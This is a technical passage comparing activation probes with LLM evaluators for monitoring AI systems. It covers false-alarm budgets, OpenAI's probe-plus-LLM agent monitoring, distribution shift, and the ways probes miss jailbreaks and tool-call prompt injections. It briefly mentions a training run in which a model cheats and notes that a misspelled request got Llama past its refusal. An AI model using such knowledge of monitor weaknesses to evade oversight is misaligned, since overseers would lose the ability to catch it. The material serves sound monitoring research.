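Precision depends heavily on p, which is a property of the customer's traffic rather than the monitor. The table gives the precision for a recall of 94%. The lower false positive rates are 0.7%, which Google's selected probe had on ordinary short prompts, and 0.05%, the share of all traffic that Anthropic's complete system flagged. Those systems detect other things and have different recalls, so the columns only show what precision such rates would give.

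| Bad sessions | False positive rate 8.7% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 55% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 58% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 12% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 16% |

The top row might describe a training run in which a model has started to cheat often. In that run, a monitor with an 8.7% false positive rate would be useful on its own, since more than half of its flags would be correct. On ordinary traffic with very few bad sessions, one flag from such a monitor would not justify blocking a user or stopping an agent.

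An LLM evaluator could still check the flagged sessions. These are 8.8% of the total, so checking them would cost about an eleventh as much as checking every session. If the evaluator cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real cases, 87 false alarms and 85 bad sessions would remain, and about half the final flags would be right. This assumes that the evaluator clears the probe's false alarms as reliably as it clears other good sessions. If the same features cause errors in both the probe and the evaluator, more false alarms will remain.

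### Checking what the probe clears

OpenAI has since adopted a similar arrangement for its own agents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the monitoring system, which the company announced on 29 October 2026. Activation probes screen the agents' activity, with thresholds set to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms. An LLM then reviews the agents' recent reasoning and actions, and another agent investigates whatever the LLM flags.

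OpenAI also takes a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear and sends it for further review. Without this sample, OpenAI couldn't use the LLM's verdicts to estimate the probes' miss rate. If reviewers find 4 bad cases in the sample, the cleared activity probably contains about 80, plus any that the reviewers fail to recognise. Adding a 5% sample to Anthropic's system would raise the share of traffic going to the LLM from 5.5% to about 10% and nearly double the cost.

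OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced training runs and for its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and sends this work straight to the LLM reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this work to save any computation.

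## Tests on new data, new models and new serving conditions

Google's mean probe, trained on short prompts, missed almost every attack in long ones, and judge probes trained on one benchmark failed on others. Both failures happened under distribution shift, which means that the data a probe is used on differs from its training data. The shop will face such a shift when it starts selling a new kind of product. Its probe may also have to work with a new version of the chatbot, or on a server that runs the same chatbot slightly differently.

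A drop in a probe's accuracy under new conditions is a reason to prefer an LLM evaluator only if the evaluator's accuracy drops less under the same conditions. McKenzie and colleagues could compare the two because they tested probes and prompted LLMs on the same real conversations. Later tests of probes under changed conditions have mostly left out LLM evaluators, so they show that probes are fragile without establishing whether LLM evaluators would do better.

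### New questions and new tasks

Papers disagree on whether probes for wrong answers work well on new data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that no two papers they surveyed used the same combination of new datasets. They therefore trained more than 2,000 probes under common conditions, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether each model's own answers were correct. Three of their test sets have short answers to questions about science, trivia and a given passage. The other three have long answers to medical questions or long summaries of news articles.

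The team scored the probes by how well they pick out answers to reject. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives four answers, two of them right. A perfect method rejects both wrong answers first, so the share of right answers among those left goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 1 and 1, an average of 0.792. Rejecting at random averages 0.5. A probe that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gives 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, an average of 0.667. The prediction-rejection ratio compares the probe's gain over chance with the perfect method's:

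(0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57

A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative ratio is worse than chance. The table gives the average ratios on Llama-3.1-8B for a small neural-network probe that reads the mean activation over the answer, and for the probability that Llama assigned to its own answer. The probability requires no training, so its ratio is the same in every row.

| Training data | Short answers: middle-layer probe | Short answers: final-layer probe | Short answers: answer's probability | Long answers: middle-layer probe |
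|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

The middle-layer probe beats the answer's probability on familiar short answers but loses to it by a wide margin on new data. Of the 11 methods that Stacey and colleagues tested, only one beat the probability on new short-answer data, by 0.02 in a single setting, and that method uses the probability itself. On long answers the probability is no better than chance, so a developer has no low-compute substitute for the probe there.

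Probes retrained on each dataset could separate right answers from wrong ones, so the activations still contain information about correctness. But the direction that separated right from wrong on one task didn't do so on another. A shop that trained its probe on its chatbot's replies about refunds might therefore have to retrain it for replies about delivery times.

Tests on familiar data can hide a bad design choice. Averaged over both models, probes on the mean activation and on the answer's last token scored 0.58 and 0.57 on familiar data, but 0.25 and 0.09 when the training data came from a different task. The choice of layer had a similar effect, and the middle layers held up best. Making the probe's network larger or more elaborate helped little, although some ways of fitting a linear probe did noticeably worse.

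For long answers, part of the apparent failure may come from the labels. In the main experiment the team measured correctness with AlignScore, a small model that checks an answer against a reference. When they used an LLM judge for both training and scoring, the probe's scores on medical questions rose from 0.39 to 0.69 on familiar data, from 0.04 to 0.31 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and from 0.19 to 0.46 after training on a different task. A probe trained on the judge's labels but scored by AlignScore got −0.08 even on familiar data, so the two measures must disagree badly about which long answers are good.

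These experiments used the LLM judge only to supply labels. They didn't compare the probes with the same judge working as an evaluator without access to the reference answer, which is the comparison the shop needs.

Stacey and colleagues also propose a remedy that measures how far each new example lies from the training data and gives the answer's probability more weight as the distance grows. On short answers from unfamiliar tasks, it scored 0.57 on Llama, the same as the probability alone, because it makes no use of the probe there.

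### Twenty-nine datasets, left out one at a time

Developers usually test a probe on examples held out at random from the same pool as the training set. If the pool combines several datasets, each one appears in both the training and test sets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, which is stricter, the developer trains the probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

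David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested probes on 29 public datasets containing 168,440 prompts. The probes read Llama-3.1-8B's activations to separate malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and scams, from harmless ones. With a random split, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message reached an AUROC of 0.998. When they held out whole datasets from training, its average AUROC fell to 0.814. The best of five probe designs, an attention probe, averaged 0.918 on the held-out datasets.

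Those averages cover only seven datasets, because AUROC needs both malicious and harmless examples and the other 22 contain just one kind. A random split makes single-class datasets very easy to classify, since a probe that has learned to recognise a dataset's style can label all of it correctly without detecting malice. The next table shows the share of prompts that three probes classified correctly, at a threshold of 0.5, in some of the datasets left out of their training.

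| Dataset left out | Contents | Linear | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmless instructions | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| xLAM | Harmless requests to use tools | 7.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT | Harmless conversations with tools | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 43.0% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| InjecAgent | Malicious instructions in tool calls | 100% | 56.1% | 6.6% |

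No design was best at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. The linear probe caught every attack in InjecAgent but also flagged nearly every harmless prompt in xLAM, so it may have been responding to tool use rather than to attacks. MultiMax missed attacks in InjecAgent but raised fewer false alarms on xLAM. All the designs flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, which is also harmless, so none of them would be practical on that kind of traffic.

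Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new source would remove many of these false alarms. David and colleagues kept it at 0.5 because a probe is often used on new data before anyone has labelled examples of it. In another test, they reset it so that each probe flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in each unseen dataset. Even then, the linear probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts on average, compared with 97.4% under a random split, and the attention probe caught 46.3%.

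The experiment did not include an LLM evaluator for comparison. One would have been useful, because some of these datasets may be hard for any method. For example, a prompt that tells a model to ignore its instructions can be an attack in one dataset and part of a harmless exercise in another.

### Ordinary typos

Much smaller changes to the input can also make a probe less accurate. The same team added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. These included hitting a neighbouring key, adding a stray capital and typing a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false positive rate, the linear probe then caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%.

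This happens because the probe reads only the last token of a message, so it gets the full effect of a typo in the last word. A typo turns the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network at the same token didn't help. Every probe that used the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points.

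Errors spread through the whole message had a different effect. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a probe that averages all the tokens equally lost 16.8 points, while the attention probe, which can give the damaged words less weight, lost 3.8.

A probe that reads one token can be made less sensitive to typos near the end of the user's message. The server can branch off after the message, as in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add a fixed passage of about 30 tokens, and take the activation at the end of the passage, where the effect of a late typo has mostly faded. With this change, the linear probe lost only 0.6 points to late typos, compared with 3.7 for a probe trained on misspelled examples. The extra passage took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and between 71 and 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

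This experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 only to check whether the models had understood the misspelled prompts as they understood the clean ones, which they had in 94.6% of cases. Typos can still affect how a language model responds. Llama refused a request for the first step in breaking into the Pentagon, but answered a badly misspelled version with general information about the building's security. An LLM evaluator might make similar mistakes, but no one measured how many.

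### Keeping to a false-alarm budget

Developers usually want a threshold that keeps false alarms below a fixed rate. Gao sets the threshold using harmless cases held out of training. In the simplest version, the threshold is the highest score among these cases, and only a higher score triggers an alarm.

Suppose the budget is 5%, and let the "true limit" be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m held-out cases score below the true limit, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This probability is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 cases, the minimum mentioned earlier. For a budget of 10%, the probability is 0.9^m, and 29 cases are enough.

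With more harmless cases, a developer can lower the threshold and catch more harmful ones. With a hundred harmless cases, the threshold can be the second-highest of their scores if the false-positive limit is 5%, or the fifth-highest if the limit is 10%.

One of Gao's experiments used a probe to predict when an AI agent would fail at tasks in customer-management software, but had only 23 harmless cases for setting the alarm threshold. The probe's AUROC of 0.874 looks usable, but 23 cases were too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 10%. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, there was an 8.9% chance (0.9^23) that the true rate would exceed 10%, which was more than the procedure allowed. The lowest rate that 23 cases can guarantee is about 12%. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Its false positive rate of zero is not evidence that it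 worked, because it would also have missed every failure.

Counting every step of every task wouldn't have solved the problem, because steps in the same task resemble one another. A developer learns much less from 20 harmless steps in one task than from 20 separate tasks. False alarms also become more likely with repeated attempts. If a probe has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A team that pays a person to investigate each flagged task should therefore set its budget per task.

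The other experiment, on malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, had enough cases. Gao let an agent attempt each case ten times and used the highest score among its harmless attempts. Gao used a hundred such cases to set a threshold for a 10% budget, with an upper estimate of 8.9% for the false alarm rate. The probe then raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.67%. The guarantee assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the first hundred, which evidently wasn't true here. If it had been, the chance of so many false alarms would have been only 0.17%.

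This time the experiment also tested a text-based method under the same change. Like the text method for refusals, it included forecasts by a larger Qwen model, so it was partly an LLM evaluator. It raised false alarms in 15 of the 75 cases and caught 22 of 38 attacks, while the probe raised 14 false alarms and caught 20 attacks. The shift in the data pushed both methods over their 10% budget for false alarms. In the experiment on predicting refusals, which had the same budget, the probe stayed within it with a false alarm rate of 8.7%, while the text method exceeded it with 11.8%.

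The shop can use 59 correct replies collected in July to justify a threshold for July's conversations. Whichever method it uses, it should check the false alarm rate again in December, when customers ask mostly about gifts and late parcels.

### Moving a probe to another model

A probe's weights are specific to the coordinate system of the model it was trained on. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, but an ordinary probe trained on one performs at chance on the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026) get around this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* by describing each text's position relative to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors.

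They run the same anchors through both models. For each new text they then calculate the angle between its activation u and the activation v of every anchor:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

Here |u| is the length of the vector u. The following example uses two anchors and two very small models, one with two numbers per activation and one with three.

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | New reply | Angles to the anchors |
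|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.73, 1) | 30°, 60° |
| Model B | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 1, 1.73) | 30°, 60° |

The two models' activations have nothing obvious in common, but the angles are the same. A probe trained on model A's angles has one weight per anchor, so a developer can apply it to model B unchanged. Real models never match this closely, but the method depends on them arranging texts in roughly similar ways.

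Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors. In their main version, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector before calculating the angles, so they didn't have to match one model's layers to another's. A new model needs one run over the anchors, but no labels or further training.

The table shows the probe's AUROC on the model it was trained on and when it is applied to a different model. For each transfer, the researchers chose the source probe that worked best on the other models for which they had labels.

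| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option in trivia questions | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be right | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

On maths, the moved probe matched an ordinary probe trained directly on the new model and kept 88% of the anchored probe's lead over chance ((0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5) = 0.88). It kept 85% on unsafe replies and 91% on trivia. It lost more when measured by the share of cases caught at a 10% false positive rate, which is closer to how a monitor operates.

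The averages include some complete failures. The transferred maths probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. Transferred probes for one set of trivia questions were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, while a probe trained on that model again did well. In both cases the new model's activations contained the information, but represented it differently from the activations the transferred probe was trained on. Transfer tended to be worse for models that were bad at the task themselves. A probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.948 on a set of exam-style questions, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Moving a probe from the larger model to the smaller one gave results near chance.

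Anchored probes also lost less accuracy than ordinary ones after Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on examples of refusals. Anchoring could therefore spare the shop from refitting its probe after every update to the chatbot. But a failure like the one on GPT-OSS-20B is still possible, so the shop should test the probe on labelled replies from each new version.

An LLM evaluator doesn't need refitting for a new chatbot, but it might grade the replies less accurately if their style is different. The experiments don't test this. Their only evaluator, Llama Guard 3, supplied the labels for unsafe replies, so the probes in that task were trained to predict its judgments.

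### Batch size and rounding

The last kind of change is in serving conditions, while the model and the data stay the same. A server handles several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and this can change the result because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers also store numbers in different formats, some of which round more coarsely than others.

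Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes for spam and film-review sentiment. The probes read activations from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three number formats: float32, which uses 32 bits per number, and float16 and bfloat16, which use 16. Bfloat16 rounds more coarsely than float16 but covers a wider range.

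When a probe read the last token of the prompt, changing these settings altered 0.076% of its verdicts. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. Verdicts from probes that read generated text changed much more often.

| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Changed where the generated text was the same | Changed where the text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
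| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The models always output the most probable next token, so without rounding they would have written the same text every time. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is output, and all the text after it may differ. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size led to a different token by token 20 in 25% of cases. In float32, the same change altered no tokens or verdicts.

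Most of this does not show up in accuracy figures. At token 20, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 points while 2.76% of verdicts changed, because roughly as many changed in each direction. A developer who wants to know whether a probe is stable should therefore compare its verdicts case by case. Khatri also found that in float16, Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold, which made them and anything a probe could read from them meaningless.

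Spam and film reviews are easy to classify, and most examples score far from the threshold. A safety monitor with a strict threshold and harder cases would probably change its verdict more often. Busy servers also use batches much larger than 16.

No LLM evaluator was tested under these changes. The nearest comparison is with the first token the models generate after the prompt. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed that token in 2.1% of cases and the probes' verdicts in 0.14%. An evaluator's verdict is also a generated token, though "yes" and "no" are seldom as close in probability as two ways of continuing a sentence. An evaluator that reasons first generates hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and a change in any of them can alter the text that follows, so there is no reason to expect it to be more stable than a probe.

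If the shop has to show later why it flagged a reply, it can save the text and run it through the model again with fixed settings before applying the probe. This makes the result repeatable but requires an extra forward pass, which removes most of the computational saving from probing the model that wrote the reply.

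## Checks on what a probe has learned to detect

A developer chooses the labels, but training determines which pattern in the activations the probe uses to match them. If two patterns match the labels equally well, the probe may rely on the wrong one, and an ordinary test won't reveal it. LLM evaluators can also rely on the wrong feature, such as the length of a response, but their prompts at least include the intended criterion. A probe has no written criterion, so a developer has to run experiments to find out what it responds to.

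### A length detector that passes its test

Suppose the shop wants a probe to detect harmful messages that try to trick its chatbot into giving refunds. Staff collect the harmful examples from known attacks, which are all long because they set up role-plays. The harmless examples are short questions about parcels. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first tracks the message's length and the second tracks trickery. Every harmful training message gives (3, 1), and every harmless one gives (−3, −1).

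Training starts with both weights at zero. Each example moves the first weight three times as far as the second, because the first number is three times as large. The result might be w = (1.5, 0.5) with b = 0. The table shows this probe's output for four kinds of message, two of which don't occur in the training data.

| Message | Activation | w·x + b | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, harmful | (3, 1) | 5 | harmful |
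| Short, harmless | (−3, −1) | −5 | harmless |
| Short, harmful | (−3, 1) | −4 | harmless (wrong) |
| Long, harmless | (3, −1) | 4 | harmful (wrong) |

If staff hold out a fifth of their messages for testing, the probe classifies all the held-out messages correctly, with an AUROC of 1. A program that counts words would do just as well on this test. In use, the probe clears a one-line message from someone posing as the manager and flags a long, honest complaint. The activations did contain the information the shop needed, since w = (0, 1) classifies all four kinds of message correctly. But training on more messages from the same sources wouldn't help, because length would match the label in those too.

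Real probes show signs of the same problem. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on superficial patterns. A drop like this is a good warning, but it doesn't identify the pattern, and a developer sees it only after testing on a dataset where the pattern no longer predicts the correct label.

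### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A flexible probe might recognise each word and memorise its usual tag. To measure this, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has one of 45 tags, chosen at random, and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

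| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but much better at memorising, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence of what ELMo's activations represent. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from each word's identity being easier to read there.

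Two later papers dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives "love" the same random tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. It argues that the task therefore rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights. A high control score can therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe's flexibility.

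A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode that property. The shop's length detector is an example. If staff give every message a random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out messages, so control accuracy is about 50%. The length detector's accuracy on the real labels is 100%, so its selectivity is about 50 points. Mukherjee and Sitaram's shuffled-label control on LLMBar was likewise near chance, although length alone predicted most of the real labels.

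Researchers can instead design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions lead to success more often than others, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B, so they must have used information besides position.

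The shop could do the same by shuffling labels separately among its long and short messages. Every long message is harmful, so shuffling would change nothing, and the control probe would also score 100%. Selectivity would be zero, which would mean the shop can't use its data to distinguish trickery from length.

### Text baselines

A text baseline can expose shortcuts that the developer hasn't thought of. The simplest common version, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives more weight to rare ones. In the shop's case, it would show that words typical of long role-plays are enough to pass the test.

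For a fair comparison, the baseline needs the same training and test data as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on their invented conversations and tested it on the real ones, where it did significantly worse than their attention probe. The probe had therefore learned more than the vocabulary of its training set. The gap was smaller in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), where TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.952 and 0.926 for probes transferred to two new models. That comparison favours TF-IDF, because it used labelled text from the test dataset while the transfer used no labels. TF-IDF did less well on sentiment, because word counts don't capture that "not bad" is praise.

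*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares each probe with the strongest of four baselines. The baselines use the question's words, its subject, its expected difficulty, and simple features such as its length and any year it mentions. The probes read the activation just before the model starts its answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, they beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points at predicting whether the answer would be right, which is less than the variation in scores between parts of the data. They beat it by 7.4 points at separating upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers.

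Kazei's explanation is that a refusal is the model's own decision, so its activations must contain that decision at some point. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may not represent that at all. But the lead for correctness varies between models. On another set of questions, it was 24.9 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 4.4 on Qwen3-1.7B.

Kazei took the best result from 29 layers for his probes but the best of only four for the baselines, so the probes would come out slightly ahead even if the activations added nothing. He measured this effect by shuffling the labels and concluded that leads of about one point shouldn't count as evidence.

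A probe that outperforms a word-count baseline may still do worse than a stronger text-based classifier. If a baseline that takes little compute matches the probe, the baseline is probably the better choice because it doesn't need access to activations.

### Test sets with misleading cues

Text baselines often do well on an ordinary test because the cues in it are genuine. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, therefore also tested probes on requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. The probes predicted three yes-or-no properties of a request to an AI agent:

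- whether it needs information from outside
- whether it needs processing, such as a calculation or comparison
- whether it would change something, such as a booking

GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 screened them. Each of the 220 that remained misleads about one property. In one, a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the agent must check live stock, but the answer is in the request. The table compares probes on Llama-3.1-8B with three text baselines trained on the same 1,600 requests.

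| Classifier | Ordinary requests, all three properties right | Misleading requests, all three right | Misleading requests, targeted property right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% | 61.82% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% | 62.27% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% | 62.27% |
| Probes | 94.02% | 60.45% | 79.09% |

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points on ordinary requests to almost 22 on misleading ones, so the probes can't have relied only on the cues that the baselines used. Misleading wording still caused errors fairly often. When the wording was misleading about processing, the probes were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were most accurate, at 97%, on whether a request would change something, but that property is also the closest to surface wording, because Choo and colleagues labelled it by the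 verbs in the request.

When Llama classified ordinary requests in writing, with four examples in the prompt, it got all three properties right for 68% of them. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had 400 times as many examples. The paper doesn't report written classifications for the misleading requests, so the results don't show whether an LLM evaluator would be less affected by the cues than a probe.

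*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) combined misleading cues with a text baseline. The study examined small "decision models", which choose an agent's next action from a record of its past actions and a description of its current state. An action can fail without an error message, as when a tap misses a button but is still recorded as a success. After such failures, the decision models chose to stop, advance or buy in 53% to 100% of cases. The team then trained linear probes on three open decision models to detect whether the last step had worked. The table gives AUROC on tasks, shopping goals and apps outside the training data.

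| Environment | Text classifier | Model's own output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 1.00 | 0.72–0.92 | 1.00 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 1.00 | 0.55–0.72 | 1.00 |
| Phone screens | 0.59 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.77–0.80 |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn against treating the two perfect scores as evidence of sophisticated hidden reasoning. In ALFWorld, a failed action produces the message "Nothing happens", which any text classifier can learn to detect. Phone screens are a harder test because the classifier has to infer the failure from a long description of the screen, and probes on the activations outperformed the text classifier there. The team also compared only cases in which the record claimed success, so a probe could not use the claim to tell success from failure. The phone probes still scored 0.74 to 0.79, while the models' own outputs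 scored 0.51 to 0.61.

### When the baseline beats the probe

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for information in a model's activations about options the model does not choose. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small network of paths and chose one of two opening moves. A probe read the model's activations just before it answered and tried to identify, from six candidates, the second stop on the path the model was about to reject. The networks came in pairs with the same best move but different rejected paths. The probe got credit only if it was right on both networks in a pair, which independent guesses would achieve 1 time in 36.

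Sion had already dropped an easier version of the question, which asked for the last stop on the rejected path. In all 300 trial networks, that stop had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have answered by finding the smallest number.

On the final test of 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline using seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. Sion had required in advance that the probe beat four baselines, but it beat only one.

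That result alone doesn't show the information was missing. In later checks, the same kind of probe couldn't reliably identify even stops that the prompt named explicitly, so it would have missed the rejected path even if the information was there. Sion improved the probe by representing each candidate stop with the model's activation at the point where it processed the stop's name, which raised the paired score on development data to about 0.69. But only two stops were possible at the second step, one on each path. A control that identified the stop on the chosen path and then picked the other one scored 0.818, so the improved probe might have been finding the rejected path's stop by elimination.

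A redesigned task swapped which of two continuations on the rejected path led to a reward but kept the choice and the candidates the same, so elimination no longer helped. This time Sion first confirmed that the probe could find information known to be in the activations. The probe identified a stop on the chosen path from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time. On the rejected path, it was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Its score rose to 70.3% when the text was in a different order, but in that order the activations for the candidates' names could also differ between the two networks.

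The shop needs the same kind of check before it relies on a probe that finds no faults. It can put known contradictions into a set of test replies and count how many the probe flags.

### Changing the activations

A baseline can show that a probe reads more than surface wording, but not whether the model depends on what the probe reads. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the model's main task. If u is a vector of length 1 in the direction that represents the property, the simplest removal is

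x′ = x − (x·u)u

In the shop's example, removing length with u = (1, 0) turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test in four steps:

1. Check that the activations contain the property.
2. Remove it and measure how much worse the model does.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and check that this does less damage.
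4. Add the property back and check that performance recovers.

The third step is necessary because almost any large enough change will damage a model.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another instead of removing part of it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used pairs of inputs that differed only in what the phone's screen showed, or only in whether the record claimed success. They patched one layer at a time and measured how much of the difference in the model's decision this reproduced. On a 32-layer model, patching layer 24 reproduced 60% of the screen's effect but only 25% of the claim's. Patching layer 30 reproduced 62% of the claim's effect. This helps explain why a probe on a middle layer can detect a failure that the model's output doesn't reflect. But patching replaces the whole activation, so it doesn't show that the direction the probe reads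 affects the decision.

Kazei tested a probe's direction by adding it to Qwen3-1.7B's activations on questions the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was slightly shorter than the activation, 97% of the responses began like refusals, typically with "As", but only 30% were refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without changing any activations, had about the same result. The direction therefore controls how the response begins but has little further influence on whether the model refuses. Random directions of the same size had no such effect.

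Kazei trained another probe on the activations from just before the model's last normalisation step. It separated refusals from wrong answers equally well, but adding its direction had half the effect. A developer therefore can't infer a direction's influence from the probe's accuracy.

### Which claim an evaluator needs

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that people often run together. For the shop's chatbot, they would be:

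- **Decodable:** a probe can tell from the activations that the reply contradicts the policy.
- **Causal:** changing those activations changes the reply.
- **Used:** the chatbot relied on that information when it wrote this particular reply.

Their experiments support the first two for LLM judges and leave the third open. Across 39 judges, how early in the network an edit could change the verdict was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on the verdict.

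For routine grading, the shop needs only the first claim. If the probe reliably flags contradictory replies, staff can correct them whether or not the chatbot used the information. Mukherjee and Sitaram demonstrated this by training a small model on preferences between answers to LLMBar questions. The model agreed with people on 46.3% of 80 test pairs when its training labels came from a judge's verdicts, 78.7% when they came from a probe on that judge, and 82.5% when they came from people. Part of the probe's gain over the verdicts may come from length, which predicts the better answer on this benchmark. Relying on length does no harm while the data stays the same, but the gain could disappear on answers where length is related to quality in a different way.

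Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used probes to block a live agent's decision to buy when the previous step seemed to have failed. They made 30% of actions fail silently so that there would be failures to detect. In WebShop, a probe trained on the agent's own earlier runs raised the success rate from 8.5% to 13.5%. Blocking purchases at random about as often lowered it to 4.5%, so the gain came from which purchases the probe blocked. A probe trained on the artificial pairs had been nearly perfect in offline tests, but it blocked 95% of live purchases and cut the success rate to 2.5%. Discovering this problem required test data from the live agent, but no intervention on the activations.

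A developer needs the second claim to hold when they want to change the model's behaviour by editing its activations, instead of acting on a flag. Kazei's results show why accuracy isn't enough for that, since many of the edited responses began as refusals but then answered anyway.

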